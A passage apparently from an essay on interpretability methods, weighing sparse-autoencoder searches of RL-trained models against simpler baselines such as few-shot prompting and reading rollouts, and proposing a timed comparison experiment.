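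One argument against screening is that simpler methods often do the same job. van der Ben and colleagues cite work in which SAEs do not consistently beat simpler baselines. In the mathematics study, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the original model's accuracy on one set of problems from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, close to the 76.0 per cent after RL. This result, obtained without examining activations, suggests that training had largely brought out an existing ability. On a harder set, the examples recovered only about a third of the gain from RL. In the Diplomacy case, someone who read a dozen late transcripts might well have noticed the emperor without using an SAE.

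Both positions can be right at different stages. Reading some rollouts and counting obvious events takes little effort and should come first. A label-free search is then useful if it finds something this first pass missed. Simple measures are often the best way to track what the search finds.

The studies do not show how much a search adds, because they did not compare it with the same amount of time spent studying the agent without one. A direct test would give two groups of people the same agent and the same number of hours. One group would start from a list of candidate patterns and the other from random rollouts and units. Researchers would then count how many of each group's findings passed a causal test, with time spent on failed leads counted toward the group's hours.
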